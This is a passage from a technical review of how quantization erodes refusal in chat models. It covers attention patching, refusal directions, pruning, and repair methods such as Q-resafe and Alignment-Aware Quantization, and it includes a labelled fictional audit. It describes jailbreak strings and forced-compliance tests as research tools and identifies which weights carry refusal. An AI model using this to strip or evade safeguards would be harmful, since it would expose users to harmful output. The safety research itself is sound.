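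The fairest test of the rule was on OLMo-2-7B, a model that was not used to develop it. The score was 100%, for which the rule prescribes one scale per 64 channels. This repair cut the flip rate on 200 AdvBench prompts from 58.0% to zero. But the first 20 calibration prompts produced no flips in the model's worst layer, and the researchers needed all 63 to calculate the score.

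## What attention weights can and cannot show about refusal

Suppose a quantized model gives the harmful word in a request less attention than the original did, and then answers the request that the original refused. Concluding that the drop in attention caused the failure to refuse requires three assumptions. The first is that the affected heads were copying information about harm from that word's position. The second is that refusal depended on that information and no other route supplied it. The third is that the failure started in the attention weights, rather than in other damage that also changed them. Comparing attention patterns tests none of these assumptions. Repairs based on this conclusion may also work poorly. For example, choosing cache layers by attention barely helped Qwen-2.5-7B.

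### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about a similar inference in 2019, when it was common to explain a model's prediction by highlighting the words it attended to most. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*, using models that read a text in both directions with a recurrent network and then applied one attention layer. They expected that if attention were a good explanation, the most attended words would also be the most important by other measures, and moving attention to other words would change the prediction.

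Attention weights did not reliably match gradient-based importance, and changing them did not reliably change the model's output. The rank correlation between attention and gradient-based importance (1 means the same order, 0 no relation) averaged between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. For many texts, the researchers also found attention weights that were near the maximum possible distance from the model's own but left its output almost unchanged. In one film review, the model attended to "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. The probability was still 0.01 when the researchers moved the attention to "was".

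One exception was recognising diabetes from hospital notes, where changing the attention did change the output for patients who had the disease, probably because a few words almost determine the answer. A plain request with one alarming word resembles this case, but a jailbreak prompt that combines several innocent phrases doesn't, so attention may be a worse guide for such prompts.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no model had computed these alternative weights, which Jain and Wallace had set by hand for each text. They trained a model to match the original model's predictions using different attention weights. It succeeded, but its weights differed less from the original's than the hand-set ones had. They then gave several sets of attention weights to a simpler classifier that processed each word on its own. On the diabetes task, its F1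 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.75 with the original model's weights, 0.50 with the new model's and 0.40 with uniform weights. The learned weights therefore contained information about which words mattered.

"Attention is not not Explanation" tested whether each task needed attention by making the attention weights uniform. On one news task, this lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention can't explain much about that task. A similar test for refusal made attention uniform in a few of Llama-2's heads, and the model often stopped refusing.

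"Attention is not Explanation" and "Attention is not not Explanation" both report that very different attention can produce the same output. A quantized copy could therefore attend differently and still refuse, and a change in attention that accompanies a flip from refusal to compliance could be a coincidence. The objection about hand-set weights doesn't apply here, since the copy computes its own attention. To measure how much attention varies by chance, Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained their model with eight random seeds. Builds with random errors would provide a similar baseline for quantization.

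The general dispute continues, but work on larger models relies more on intervening in attention than on correlating it with importance. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) sets a useful standard by first verifying that an intervention has moved 16–24% of the attention, then checking whether behaviour changes in the predicted direction.

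A successful intervention on attention can mislead, because it can improve a quantized model without repairing the damage from quantization. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) steered attention towards the answer in 30 heads of models whose activations had been quantized to 4 bits. In Llama-3.2-3B, this raised a retrieval score from 0.431 to 0.593. But the same steering raised the full-precision model's score about as much, to 0.659, so the gap between the two models remained.

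### Large weights on small vectors

An attention weight is only one of the two factors that determine what a head copies from a token. The head's output is

y = Σⱼ aⱼ f(xⱼ)

where f(xⱼ) is token *j*'s vector after the value and output matrices have transformed it. If f(xⱼ) is close to zero, the head copies almost nothing from that token, however large the weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured the length of the whole product, ‖aⱼ f(xⱼ)‖.

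In a test on 992 Wikipedia passages, BERT, an earlier language model, gave a separator token very large attention weights, but the vectors it copied from that token were short. Across heads and passages, attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69 for separators and only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. BERT apparently attends to the separator when a head has nothing useful to copy, which is also the usual explanation for attention sinks.

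The correction can reverse the ranking of two tokens. Suppose a head gives the sink a weight of 0.80 and the harmful word 0.06. If their transformed vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 4, the contributions are 0.08 and 0.24. The harmful word contributes three times as much as the sink, even though its attention weight is less than a tenth as large.

The vector f(xⱼ) may be long but point in a direction unrelated to refusal, so a natural extension is to replace its length with its component along the refusal direction, pⱼ = f(xⱼ) · r̂. The token's contribution to refusal is then aⱼpⱼ, and quantization's change to it splits into three terms, like the change in the head's output.

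Suppose the attention weight a falls from 0.30 to 0.24 and the content term p falls from 2 to 1.5. The contribution, a times p, drops from 0.60 to 0.36. Lost attention lowers it by 0.12, damaged content lowers it by 0.15, and the product of the two changes adds back 0.03. Comparing only the attention weights would show a 20% drop and miss the damage to content, which is the larger of the two losses.

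This suits heads that write directly along the refusal direction. For a head that detects harm, the harmfulness direction is probably the better choice.

### When the harmful word is no longer where the harm is

Each position in an attention pattern is labeled with its input token, but from the second layer on, it also holds whatever earlier heads copied into it. A head in a late layer could therefore get information about the harm in "How do I kill a person?" from the question mark's position, without attending to "person". Jain and Wallace's models had the same problem because their recurrent networks mixed the words before the attention layer. When they used a simpler network that kept each word separate, the correlation between attention and importance rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

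Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, traced this movement in vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. They asked three models whether a picture and a request were safe together. Some pairs of requests differed in only one word. For example, a photo of a railing at a cliff edge was paired with "Can I stand behind the railing?" and "Can I stand beyond the railing?" They copied the residual stream at one position from the safe run into the unsafe run and checked whether the verdict changed to safe.

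In the first layers, copying the position of the changed word restored the safe verdict almost completely. In the middle layers, copying the text after the word restored much of the verdict instead. Copying the final token had almost no effect until layer 45 of 64 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 19 of 28 in InternVL3-8B and 26 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B. After that layer, copying the final token alone was nearly enough to restore the verdict.

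They then blocked attention between chosen positions and measured how much of the difference between the safe and unsafe verdicts remained. These are the results for the pairs that differ in one word:

| Blocked attention | Difference that remained |
|---|---|
| From the final token to the changed word | At least 92% |
| From the text after the word to the word | 55–70% |
| From the final token to the text after the word | 18–51% |
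| From the final token to both | 12–20% |

The final token's attention to the harmful word hardly mattered here, even when the researchers blocked it in every layer. Although this attention is the most obvious number to compare between an original model and its quantized copy, a copy could lose all of it and still reach the right verdict, or keep it and fail because one of the two indirect steps had broken.

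These models were answering a direct question about safety, which is different from refusing a request. In Chu and colleagues' work on text-only models, zeroing heads that attend strongly from the last prompt token to the harmful word weakened the refusal signal. This doesn't show that the connection between those two tokens carried the signal, because zeroing a head removes everything it copies from every position.

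A more reliable comparison measures attention at both steps. The first is attention from the tokens after the harmful word to the word itself, in the early and middle layers. The second is attention from the last template token to those intermediate tokens, in later layers. Copying the residual stream between a harmful prompt and its harmless partner in the original model can show where the first step ends and the second begins.

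### Refusal in the feed-forward layers

Most of the learned refusal behaviour may also lie outside attention. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) used two pairs of models. The models in each pair had the same architecture, but only one was safety-trained. They copied some of the safety-trained model's matrices into the other model and counted how many harmful requests the hybrid refused. They tested only requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered.

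In the larger of their tests, copying all the attention matrices produced 8 refusals out of 100, while copying all the feed-forward matrices (often called MLP weights) produced 61. In all six of the smaller comparisons, copying the feed-forward matrices produced at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention matrices. However, the hybrid with the feed-forward matrices also refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for the hybrid with the attention matrices.

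The feed-forward matrices in layers 8 to 11 had the most consistent effect. When the researchers added blocks of four layers one at a time, always choosing the most useful, they picked this block first in all six searches. The effects of the blocks didn't add up. In the larger test, adding six of the seven blocks together gave 64 refusals, while adding all seven gave 61. The separate effects of attention heads might not add up either.

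This doesn't rule out an important role for attention. The feed-forward matrices hold several times as many parameters as the attention matrices in these models, so copying them changes more of the model. The method also finds only what differs between the two models, so it could miss heads that learned to detect harm before safety training, as Llama-2's apparently did. Zong and colleagues say they identify where the information is stored, not how the model computes with it.

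Their result does offer another plausible explanation for a flip. A 4-bit build usually rounds the feed-forward matrices as well, and an error there can alter attention in later layers. An error in layer 10's feed-forward step might make the refusal fail and separately cause a head in layer 20 to attend less to the harmful word, in which case the lost attention would be a symptom of the error rather than the cause of the flip.

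Whether a reply is harmful also depends on more than whether the model refuses. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) zeroed about 0.0005–0.001% of a model's parameters, which greatly reduced the harmful content it produced under jailbreaks and left most other abilities largely intact. Models could lose either the ability to write harmful replies or the ability to refuse while keeping the other. A quantized copy that produces fewer harmful replies may therefore not be refusing more. The margin of refusal over compliance is a better measure of refusal than the harmfulness of the reply.

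### An intact refusal direction is not enough

If attention weights are unreliable, the refusal direction is another possible sign of safety failures. Chhabra and Khalili found that its layer and token position stayed the same after quantization. They also compared its angle and ran the same analysis on pruned models, which are compressed by setting many of their weights to zero. In all four quantized models, two made with AWQ and two with an 8-bit method called LLM.int8(), the direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original model's. In four of the five pruned models, it came from a different layer or token position. Chhabra and Khalili concluded that this difference explains why quantized models are safer than pruned ones.

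However, they reported refusal tests only for the original and pruned models, so they didn't test whether an unchanged direction guarantees unchanged refusals. Among the pruned models, the direction is a poor predictor of refusal. The table shows how often each model failed to refuse 100 harmful requests, asked plainly or with added text designed to defeat refusal. Wanda and magnitude pruning are two ways of choosing which weights to remove, and Wanda uses sample text to do so.

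| Model | Similarity to the original direction | Plain requests | With added string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, original | 1 | 16% | 9% |
| Wanda, refusals as sample text | 0.35 | 17% | 13% |
| Wanda, general sample text | 0.54 | 17% | 24% |
| Magnitude pruning | 0.34 | 60% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Wanda, refusals as sample text | 0.73 | 1% | 4% |
| Wanda, general sample text | 0.90 | 4% | 13% |

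In both families, the Wanda model whose direction had changed less was more vulnerable to the added string. The Llama-3 model with a similarity of 0.90 was also the only pruned model whose direction still came from the original layer and position. The sample text probably explains this, since including refusals in it should protect the weights used for refusal. But the similarity of the direction didn't predict the loss.

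In Kadadekar's audit of quantized models, the refusal direction hardly moved even in builds that had lost most of their refusals, so a stable direction doesn't show that a model still refuses. The strength of the signal along that direction isn't a reliable sign either, because Kaya found that it shifted in builds whose behaviour stayed the same.

To repair the pruned models, Chhabra and Khalili proposed Artificially Inducing Refusal Direction, or AIRD. It takes the layer where the original model's refusal direction **r** was found and changes the matrices there that write to the residual stream, which are the attention output and feed-forward output matrices:

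W′ = W + α **r** **r**ᵀ W

For any input, this multiplies the part of the output along **r** by 1 + α‖**r**‖² and leaves the rest unchanged. With α = 0.01 and a direction of length 10, that part doubles. They used α = 0.01 for the feed-forward matrix and α = 0.02 for the attention matrix.

AIRD lowered the rate of successful attacks in most tests, by up to 41% (from 17% to about 10% on plain requests in one Llama-2 model). Scores on five ability tests changed by no more than 2 points. The exact figures need some caution, because one reported reduction is 18.4% of a rate of 1 in 100, which is less than one prompt. The evaluation also didn't measure refusals of harmless requests, which could rise if AIRD amplifies a weak refusal signal on those too. Since AIRD strengthens a layer's output, it wouldn't correct a head that attends to the wrong tokens.

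### Changing attention can change a verdict

There is direct evidence that attention can affect a model's safety judgement. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues collected 59 cases in which a model recognised a hazard in a picture but judged the picture and request safe. For example, a model might correctly report that a traffic light is red but judge it safe to cross. In these cases, attention from the text after the picture to the hazardous region was weaker than in cases the model judged correctly.

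The researchers multiplied the attention from this text to the hazardous region by 16 before normalising the weights, which is the same as adding 2.8 to each score before the softmax. The models then judged 19 of the 59 cases to be unsafe. Boosting an equal number of random picture tokens changed the judgment in only 10. Across the three models, boosting the hazardous region changed the difference between the "safe" and "unsafe" scores 2.6 to 4 times as much as boosting random tokens did.

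A second version didn't require knowing where the hazard was. It estimated how far each picture token would push the text towards "unsafe" if the heads attended only to that token, which is close to the projection pⱼ above. It then multiplied the attention to the top 10% of tokens by 32. This corrected 32 of the 59 cases, while boosting random tokens corrected about 14, and it wrongly flagged 15 of 142 safe pictures. The same boost in later layers corrected only one case, presumably because the text tokens had stopped drawing information from the picture by then.

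So increasing attention to the right tokens in the right layers can restore a missed judgement. The tests are weaker evidence about quantization, because none of them involved rounding error and a boost of 16 or 32 times is much larger than most changes 4-bit rounding is likely to cause. The random boosts also corrected some cases, so an experiment without that control would have overstated the effect.

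### A patching test for quantized models

Patching could directly test whether changed attention explains a lost refusal. Below is a proposed procedure that no published study seems to have run on quantized models and harmful prompts. It uses the same tokens in both models and a set of heads chosen in advance from ablations of the original model.

1. Run the original on a prompt, save the attention weights of the chosen heads and record the margin of refusal over compliance, m_O.
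2. Run the quantized copy and record its margin, m_Q.
3. Run the copy again with the original's attention weights in the chosen heads. The copy keeps its own value vectors and computes everything else itself. Record the new margin, m_P.
4. Reverse the patch by running the original with the copy's attention weights, and record the margin, m_R.

Two ratios summarise the result:

recovery = (m_P − m_Q)/(m_O − m_Q)

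damage = (m_O − m_R)/(m_O − m_Q)

If the original's margin is 2, the copy's is −1 and the patch raises the copy's to 1.4, the recovery is 2.4/3, or 80%. Both ratios become unstable when the two models have similar margins, so it is better to set a minimum gap in advance and report the raw changes as well. For a model whose replies diverge after the opening, such as Kaya's Qwen2.5-3B, the margin should also be measured at later positions in a forced reply.

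The patch should also be tested on prompts that didn't flip, because almost any disturbance might return some flipped prompts to refusal. Prompts that had a similar margin in the original model but didn't flip provide a comparison, and harmless prompts show whether the patch simply makes the quantized copy refuse more.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two further controls that would suit this test. One patches the same number of heads, chosen at random from outside the set of interest. The other takes the patch from a prompt with the same structure but different content. Here, the patch could be the original model's attention on another request of the same length. If either control restores the margin as well as the real patch does, the result gives little evidence about the chosen heads' attention to this request.

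It makes sense to patch the chosen heads together as well as one at a time. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, restoring heads in a quantized model recovered retrieval only when the researchers restored them as a group. Patching between the original and the quantized copy also matters, because a part of the model can be important without being the part that rounding damaged. In *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs* (2026), initial patching located important computation in the first and last feed-forward layers, but keeping those layers at 8 bits recovered no more than 13% of the quantization gap in six of nine models.

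If the controls do little, the two directions of the patch can be read together:

| Original's attention in the copy | Copy's attention in the original | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Margin recovers | Margin falls by a similar amount | Changed attention accounts for that part of the lost margin |
| Margin recovers | Margin barely falls | Changed attention does harm only alongside the copy's other errors, or the original compensates for it |
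| Margin barely recovers | Margin falls | Changed attention can weaken refusal, but the copy's other errors prevent recovery |
| Margin barely recovers | Margin barely falls | The change in these heads is a side effect or doesn't matter |

When patching the attention weights barely restores the margin, a useful next step is to patch each head's whole output, which also depends on the values. If that restores the margin, the damage lies in what the heads copy. If it doesn't, the next places to look are the feed-forward layers and the remaining heads.

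The table uses margins because refusals alone can be misleading. Suppose changed attention lowers the margin by 2 and other errors lower it by another 2. If the original's margin is 3, the copy's is −1. Restoring attention raises the copy's margin to 1, so it refuses, while the reverse patch lowers the original's margin to 1, so it still refuses. If the original's margin is 1, the copy's is −3. Restoring attention then raises the copy's margin only to −1, so it still doesn't refuse, while the reverse patch lowers the original's margin to −1, so it stops refusing. Attention accounts for half of the loss in both cases.

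Even a full recovery wouldn't show where the failure began. The original model computes its attention in layer 20, for example, from an undamaged residual stream, so copying that attention into the quantized model can also undo the effects of an error in layer 10. To check for this, one can replace only the chosen heads' query and key matrices with the 16-bit originals, without patching the attention weights. If the margin recovers as much as before, rounding in those matrices caused the loss. If it recovers only when the attention weights are patched, the heads were receiving damaged inputs. In models with grouped-query attention, replacing a key matrix also changes the other heads that share it, so this test should replace a whole group at a time.

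## Acting on a result: decisions and repairs

A developer who has compared a quantized build with its original must decide whether to release, repair or discard it. That decision should be based on the build's behaviour, because no internal measurement has yet reliably predicted lost refusals. Kaya recommends using 8 bits where memory allows and testing every 4-bit build against its original, since nothing in the study predicted which builds would shift. Besides the refusal direction, Kadadekar looked at how uncertain each build was about its first token and how confident it was overall, but neither separated the dangerous builds from the rest.

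Kadadekar's most successful predictor, the Refusal Template Stability Index, is also calculated from behaviour. It combines changes in how long a build's refusals are and how varied their openings are. It flagged all ten builds that had lost refusals while their quality scores held up, and rated 23 of the 45 quantized builds as low-risk. But Kadadekar fitted it to these same builds, and computing it requires replies to harmful requests. A developer who has those replies can count the refusals directly. Comparing attention is more useful after that count, to find where in the model a fault lies.

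### Four possible results

In this table, refusals count as lost if the build's net shift towards compliance is statistically significant and larger than an 8-bit build's. Attention counts as changed if heads chosen in advance lose more attention to the harmful word than they do in any build with random errors of the same size.

| Attention | Refusals | Conclusion | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Lost | Attention may explain the loss | Hold the build back and run the patching test |
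| Changed | Kept | The change did no visible harm on these prompts | Compare refusal margins and try harder prompts |
| Unchanged | Lost | The fault probably lies elsewhere | Hold the build back and check head outputs and feed-forward layers |
| Unchanged | Kept | The tests found no fault | Release the build if the tests were large enough |

When both have changed, the cause could be an error in an earlier layer, and repairing the affected heads would then do little.

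If attention has changed but the model still refuses, other heads may be compensating, or the original margin of refusal over compliance may have been large enough to absorb the change. Suppose the average margin has fallen from 3 to 1. The build still refuses plain requests, but a jailbreak now has a smaller margin to overcome, so the developer should test jailbreak prompts and responses that are forced to begin with compliance. If the margins haven't fallen, repairing the build is an unnecessary risk, because any repair changes its rounding errors.

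An unchanged attention pattern does not justify releasing a build that has lost refusals. The damage may be in the value matrices or the feed-forward layers. The comparison may also have covered the wrong positions. For example, it may have covered only the last template token when the replies diverge later, as Mistral-7B's did with a quantized cache.

If neither has changed, the strength of the evidence depends on the number of prompts. When none of 300 refusals flips, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 1%. This follows from the rule of thumb that the 95% upper limit is 3 divided by the number of trials. The result applies only to the build tested.

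### An invented audit

This audit and all its numbers are fictional. A developer has an 8-billion-parameter chat model with 32 layers of 32 heads, and every four heads share a set of keys. The developer makes an 8-bit and a 4-bit build and gives all three models the same 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests. Some harmless requests imitate the style of jailbreaks because plain safe requests didn't reveal the over-refusal in Kaya's Llama-3.2-3B build.

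| | Original | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 540 | 538 | 492 |
| Refusals that flipped to compliance | – | 12 | 66 |
| New refusals of harmful requests | – | 10 | 18 |
| Harmless requests refused | 20 | 20 | 21 |

The 4-bit build stopped refusing 66 of the 540 prompts that the original refused (12.2%) and began refusing 18 others, so its refusal rate fell from 90% to 82%. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split of 66 to 18 would almost never occur by chance. The developer holds the build back and compares its attention weights with the original's.

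Before making the builds, the developer chose ten heads by ablation in the original model. Four of them, in layer 12, share keys and so count as one group. On pairs of prompts that differ in one word, this group's average attention to the harmful word falls from 0.24 to 0.15, while its attention to the harmless counterpart falls from 0.10 to 0.09. The harmful word therefore loses 0.08 more than its counterpart. In 19 random builds, this difference does not exceed 0.03 for any chosen head.

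The developer then runs the patching test on the 66 flipped prompts. Their average margin is 1.6 in the original and −0.8 in the 4-bit build. Copying the original's attention weights into the four heads raises the build's margin to 0.9, which recovers 71% of the 2.4-point drop. The same patch in four random heads raises it only to −0.6. Replacing the four heads' query and key matrices with the 16-bit originals raises it to 0.8. Most of the recoverable damage therefore comes from rounding in those matrices rather than from damaged inputs.

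The developer's file format stores each matrix at one precision, so the repair keeps all of layer 12's query and key matrices at 16 bits. They hold about 21 million weights, and storing them at 16 bits instead of 4.5 adds about 30 MB to a 4.5 GB file.

The retest uses 600 new harmful requests and 250 new harmless ones. The original refuses 536 of the harmful requests, the unrepaired build 490 and the repaired build 531. The original and the repaired build differ on 45 harmful requests, of which only the original refuses 25 and only the repaired build refuses 20. By the formula given earlier, a test of this size can reliably detect a shift of about 3 percentage points, so a smaller loss may remain. The original refuses 19 of the harmless requests and the repaired build 21.

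Suppose the developer had instead amplified the refusal direction, as AIRD does, and the build had refused 560 of the harmful requests and 48 of the harmless ones. It would look safer than the original if the developer checked only the harmful requests, but the refusals of harmless requests would show that it had become more likely to refuse in general.

### Keeping chosen weights at higher precision

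Extra bits don't help if they go to the wrong weights. Kaya also tested a build of Qwen2.5-3B that mixes 4-bit and 6-bit matrices and uses 4.77 bits per weight, compared with 4.50 in the default build. Under a forced start, its rate of harmful replies rose by 8.0 points, compared with 6.2 for the default build.

A developer who hasn't located a fault can rank weights by their importance to refusal. Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, give each weight *w* the score

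I(w) = |w| · ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the root-sum-square, over all reply tokens, of the input that the weight multiplies. They compute the score once on refusals of harmful requests and once on replies to ordinary instructions. They then take the top weights from the first ranking and remove any that are also at the top of the second.

For example, a weight of 0.5 whose input has size 2 on both refusals and ordinary replies scores 1.0 for safety and 1.0 for general use. A weight of 0.2 whose input has size 6 on refusals and 1 on ordinary replies scores 1.2 for safety and 0.2 for general use. With a cutoff of 0.9, only the second weight counts as specific to safety. This distinction helps in studying refusal, but a quantizer that protected only safety-specific weights would leave the first weight unprotected, even though refusal may also depend on it.

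*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* uses gradients instead:

safety score = I_safe − β · I_general

Each *I* is the average squared gradient of the model's loss with respect to the weight, which measures how strongly the loss responds to a small change in it. The safety term uses harmful requests from AdvBench, and the general term uses ordinary instructions. The method adds a similar score for social bias, keeps the top 60% of weights at 16 bits, and quantizes the rest to 4 bits with AWQ.

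The table shows how often models reply harmfully to a set of English requests they should refuse, and how often they reply safely to harmful requests in Korean.

| Model | Harmful, original | Harmful, AWQ | Harmful, protected | Safe in Korean, original | Safe in Korean, AWQ | Safe in Korean, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 5.4% | 8.0% | 6.6% | 50.9% | 45.3% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
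| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.2% | 3.6% | 3.3% | 81.3% | 80.2% | 90.1% |

AWQ did little damage in English, so there was little to repair. The Korean result for Llama is hard to interpret as preserving the original's behavior, because keeping most weights exact should bring the build closer to the original's 15.2%, but the protected build reached 66.1%. It may refuse more, or the test conditions may have differed. None of the safety benchmarks measured refusals of harmless requests, though the protected builds followed general instructions about as well as the originals.

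The method also needs a lot of memory. Keeping 60% of the weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4 averages 11.2 bits per weight, so the file is at least 70% of the original's size. Keeping only 20% at 16 bits lowers the average to 6.4 bits. At that setting, Llama's rate of harmful replies was 4.8%, but its accuracy on a multiple-choice safety test fell from 76.5% to 73.8%.

Neither ranking uses attention, but *From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role* (2026) fine-tunes quantized weights so that the model's attention patterns match the original's. In GPT-2 at 4 bits, this moved the weights further from their original values but cut the attention error by a third and improved both perplexity and accuracy. The term that compares attention patterns accounted for 88% of the gain. Giving some weights more bits than others recovered 77–90% of what uniform 3-bit quantization had lost in Mistral-7B,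 but it raised GPT-2's perplexity from 38.35 to 86.36. These experiments did not measure refusals, so it is unknown whether matching attention in this way would restore them.

### Q-resafe

*Q-resafe* retrains part of the quantized model, using the original as a guide:

1. Give each calibration prompt to both models. Label the original's reply as preferred and the quantized model's reply as rejected.
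2. Score each weight by the size of its value times its gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. Select the top 60%, and repeat the selection every 1,000 steps.
3. Train a correction to the selected weights, built from the product of two thin matrices. Quantize the correction and add it to the model.

The training uses direct preference optimization, whose loss for one prompt is

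−log σ(β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)])

Here y⁺ is the preferred reply, y⁻ is the rejected one, π is the probability under the model being patched, and π₀ is the probability before patching. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the patched model makes the original's reply more probable and the quantized model's reply less probable. The method does not check which reply is safer. If the original complied with a harmful request and the quantized model refused it, the patch would train the model to comply.

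These are the rates of harmful replies at 4 bits with harmless calibration text:

| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 9.2% |
| AQLM | 18.5% | 25.3% |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 20.7% |
| QLoRA | 42.3% | 39.4% |
| Q-resafe | 1.8% | 10.1% |

The patched models stayed useful. On MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, the patched Llama scored 7.1, compared with 6.7 for the original, and the patched Gemma scored 6.8, compared with 6.3. *Q-resafe* reports no test of whether the patch increased refusals of harmless requests.

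It is unclear how much of the repaired damage came from rounding. AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA, as used here, all fine-tune the model as well as quantizing it, and fine-tuning can weaken refusals by itself. In Llama, their 8-bit builds (17.1%, 15.1% and 41.7% unsafe, respectively) were almost as unsafe as their 4-bit builds, although 8-bit rounding errors are far smaller.

Another test of mixed precision used AWQ without fine-tuning, keeping the safety-critical weights at 16 bits and quantizing the others to 4. At a temperature of 0.95, Llama's rate of harmful replies was 29.8% in the original model, 37.1% with AWQ, and 30.6% with AWQ and the critical weights protected. For Gemma, the rates were 9.4%, 15.2% and 9.8%. But the plain 8-bit AWQ build of Llama also reached 35.5%, so something other than rounding may have affected this comparison too.

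The full method took 1.2 GPU hours for Llama and produced a 3.5 GB file, compared with 12.6 GB for the original. Correcting every weight took 2.1 hours and gave a harmful-reply rate of 1.6%, while correcting only the top 20% took half an hour and gave 13.9%. Either refusal in this test depended on more than a small set of weights, or the ranking failed to find that set. When *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* compared its ranking with Q-resafe's on Llama-3.1-8B, each ranking did better on one of two sets of harmful requests.

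### Alignment-Aware Quantization

Instead of patching a finished build, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety*, change how the model is rounded. Their method leaves the trained weights W alone and learns a transformation T to apply before rounding. For any input X,

WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X)

so the transformation has no effect at full precision but changes the errors that rounding causes. AWQ's trick of doubling a weight and halving its input is a simple example. Here T also includes rotations, and GPTQ does the final rounding.

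The method chooses T by comparing next-token probabilities in three models: the quantized one, the aligned original and the base model from before alignment training. It minimises a contrastive loss:

L = KL(aligned ‖ quantized) − α · KL(base ‖ quantized)

The first term pulls the quantized model towards the aligned one, using the aligned model's 500 most probable tokens. The second pushes it away from the base model, using the 500 tokens on which the aligned and base models differ most. Wee and colleagues set α to 0.75.

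Suppose there are only two possible first words, "Sorry" and "Sure". The aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model 0.2 and 0.8. The table shows the loss for three possible quantized models:

| P("Sorry") in the quantized model | KL from aligned | KL from base | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.53 | −0.28 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 1.36 | −1.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 3.19 | −2.24 |

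The loss penalises drifting back towards the base model, but it is lower still when the quantized model outputs "Sorry" with probability 0.99, which is more often than the aligned model does. Wee and colleagues argue that the full-vocabulary version of the loss, with α at 1, is lowest when the quantized and aligned models match exactly. The example contradicts that at α = 1 as well, where the loss is −1.36 for a match and −3.04 at 0.99. The transformation can change the model only through its rounding errors, which limits how far it can overshoot the aligned model. Even so, the loss could encourage over-refusal, and they don't report how often the model refuses harmless requests.

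The researchers quantized the weights and activations of five chat models to 4 bits and measured accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. OSTQuant is the same quantizer without the contrastive loss.

| Model | Original | OSTQuant | Alignment-Aware Quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6% | 57.5% | 60.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.0% | 48.9% | 49.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 57.1% | 57.8% |

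In the other two models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen2-7B, the two methods differed by less than a point. Average accuracy on 11 general tasks was 0.2 points higher than with OSTQuant in Llama-3.1-8B, but 1.1 points lower in Llama-2-7B and 0.4 points lower in Mistral-7B.

The gain also depends on the settings. With 50 tokens in the second term instead of 500, Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.4%, no better than OSTQuant. The comparison that favoured 500 used SafetyBench itself. SafetyBench doesn't measure refusals, but the study also tested Qwen2-7B on harmful requests, and the method had the lowest attack success rate of the quantizers compared.

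The method adds little computing time. Optimising Llama-2-7B took 26 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, compared with 22 for OSTQuant, and the finished model runs no slower. The method requires the base model as well as the aligned one, but no safety data. Calibration used 128 samples from Wikipedia articles, so any benefit for refusals must carry over from differences between the two models on ordinary text.

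### Choosing a repair

If patching has traced the fault to a few matrices, the natural first repair is to store them at higher precision, because this takes little memory and no training. The attention comparison helps narrow the search for these matrices. Attention was less useful for choosing which cache layers to protect in tests by Xu and colleagues.

Critical Weight Protection, Q-resafe and Alignment-Aware Quantization use gradients or output probabilities, not attention weights, so developers can still use them when refusals have disappeared but attention looks normal. Q-resafe suits a developer who can do some training and has the original model to generate preferred replies. Alignment-Aware Quantization suits one who has the base model and is willing to quantize again from the start.

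If the model had already lost refusals during fine-tuning, restoring the unquantized model's attention or weights would not bring them back. *Q-realign* (2026) addresses that case by using the quantization step to recover safety. *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* (Le, 2026) proposes projecting the parameters of a fine-tuned quantized model back towards directions associated with safe behaviour, and keeping safety-related neurons at higher precision.

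Any repair produces a new build with its own errors, so that build needs the same paired test as the first one, on new harmful and harmless requests.
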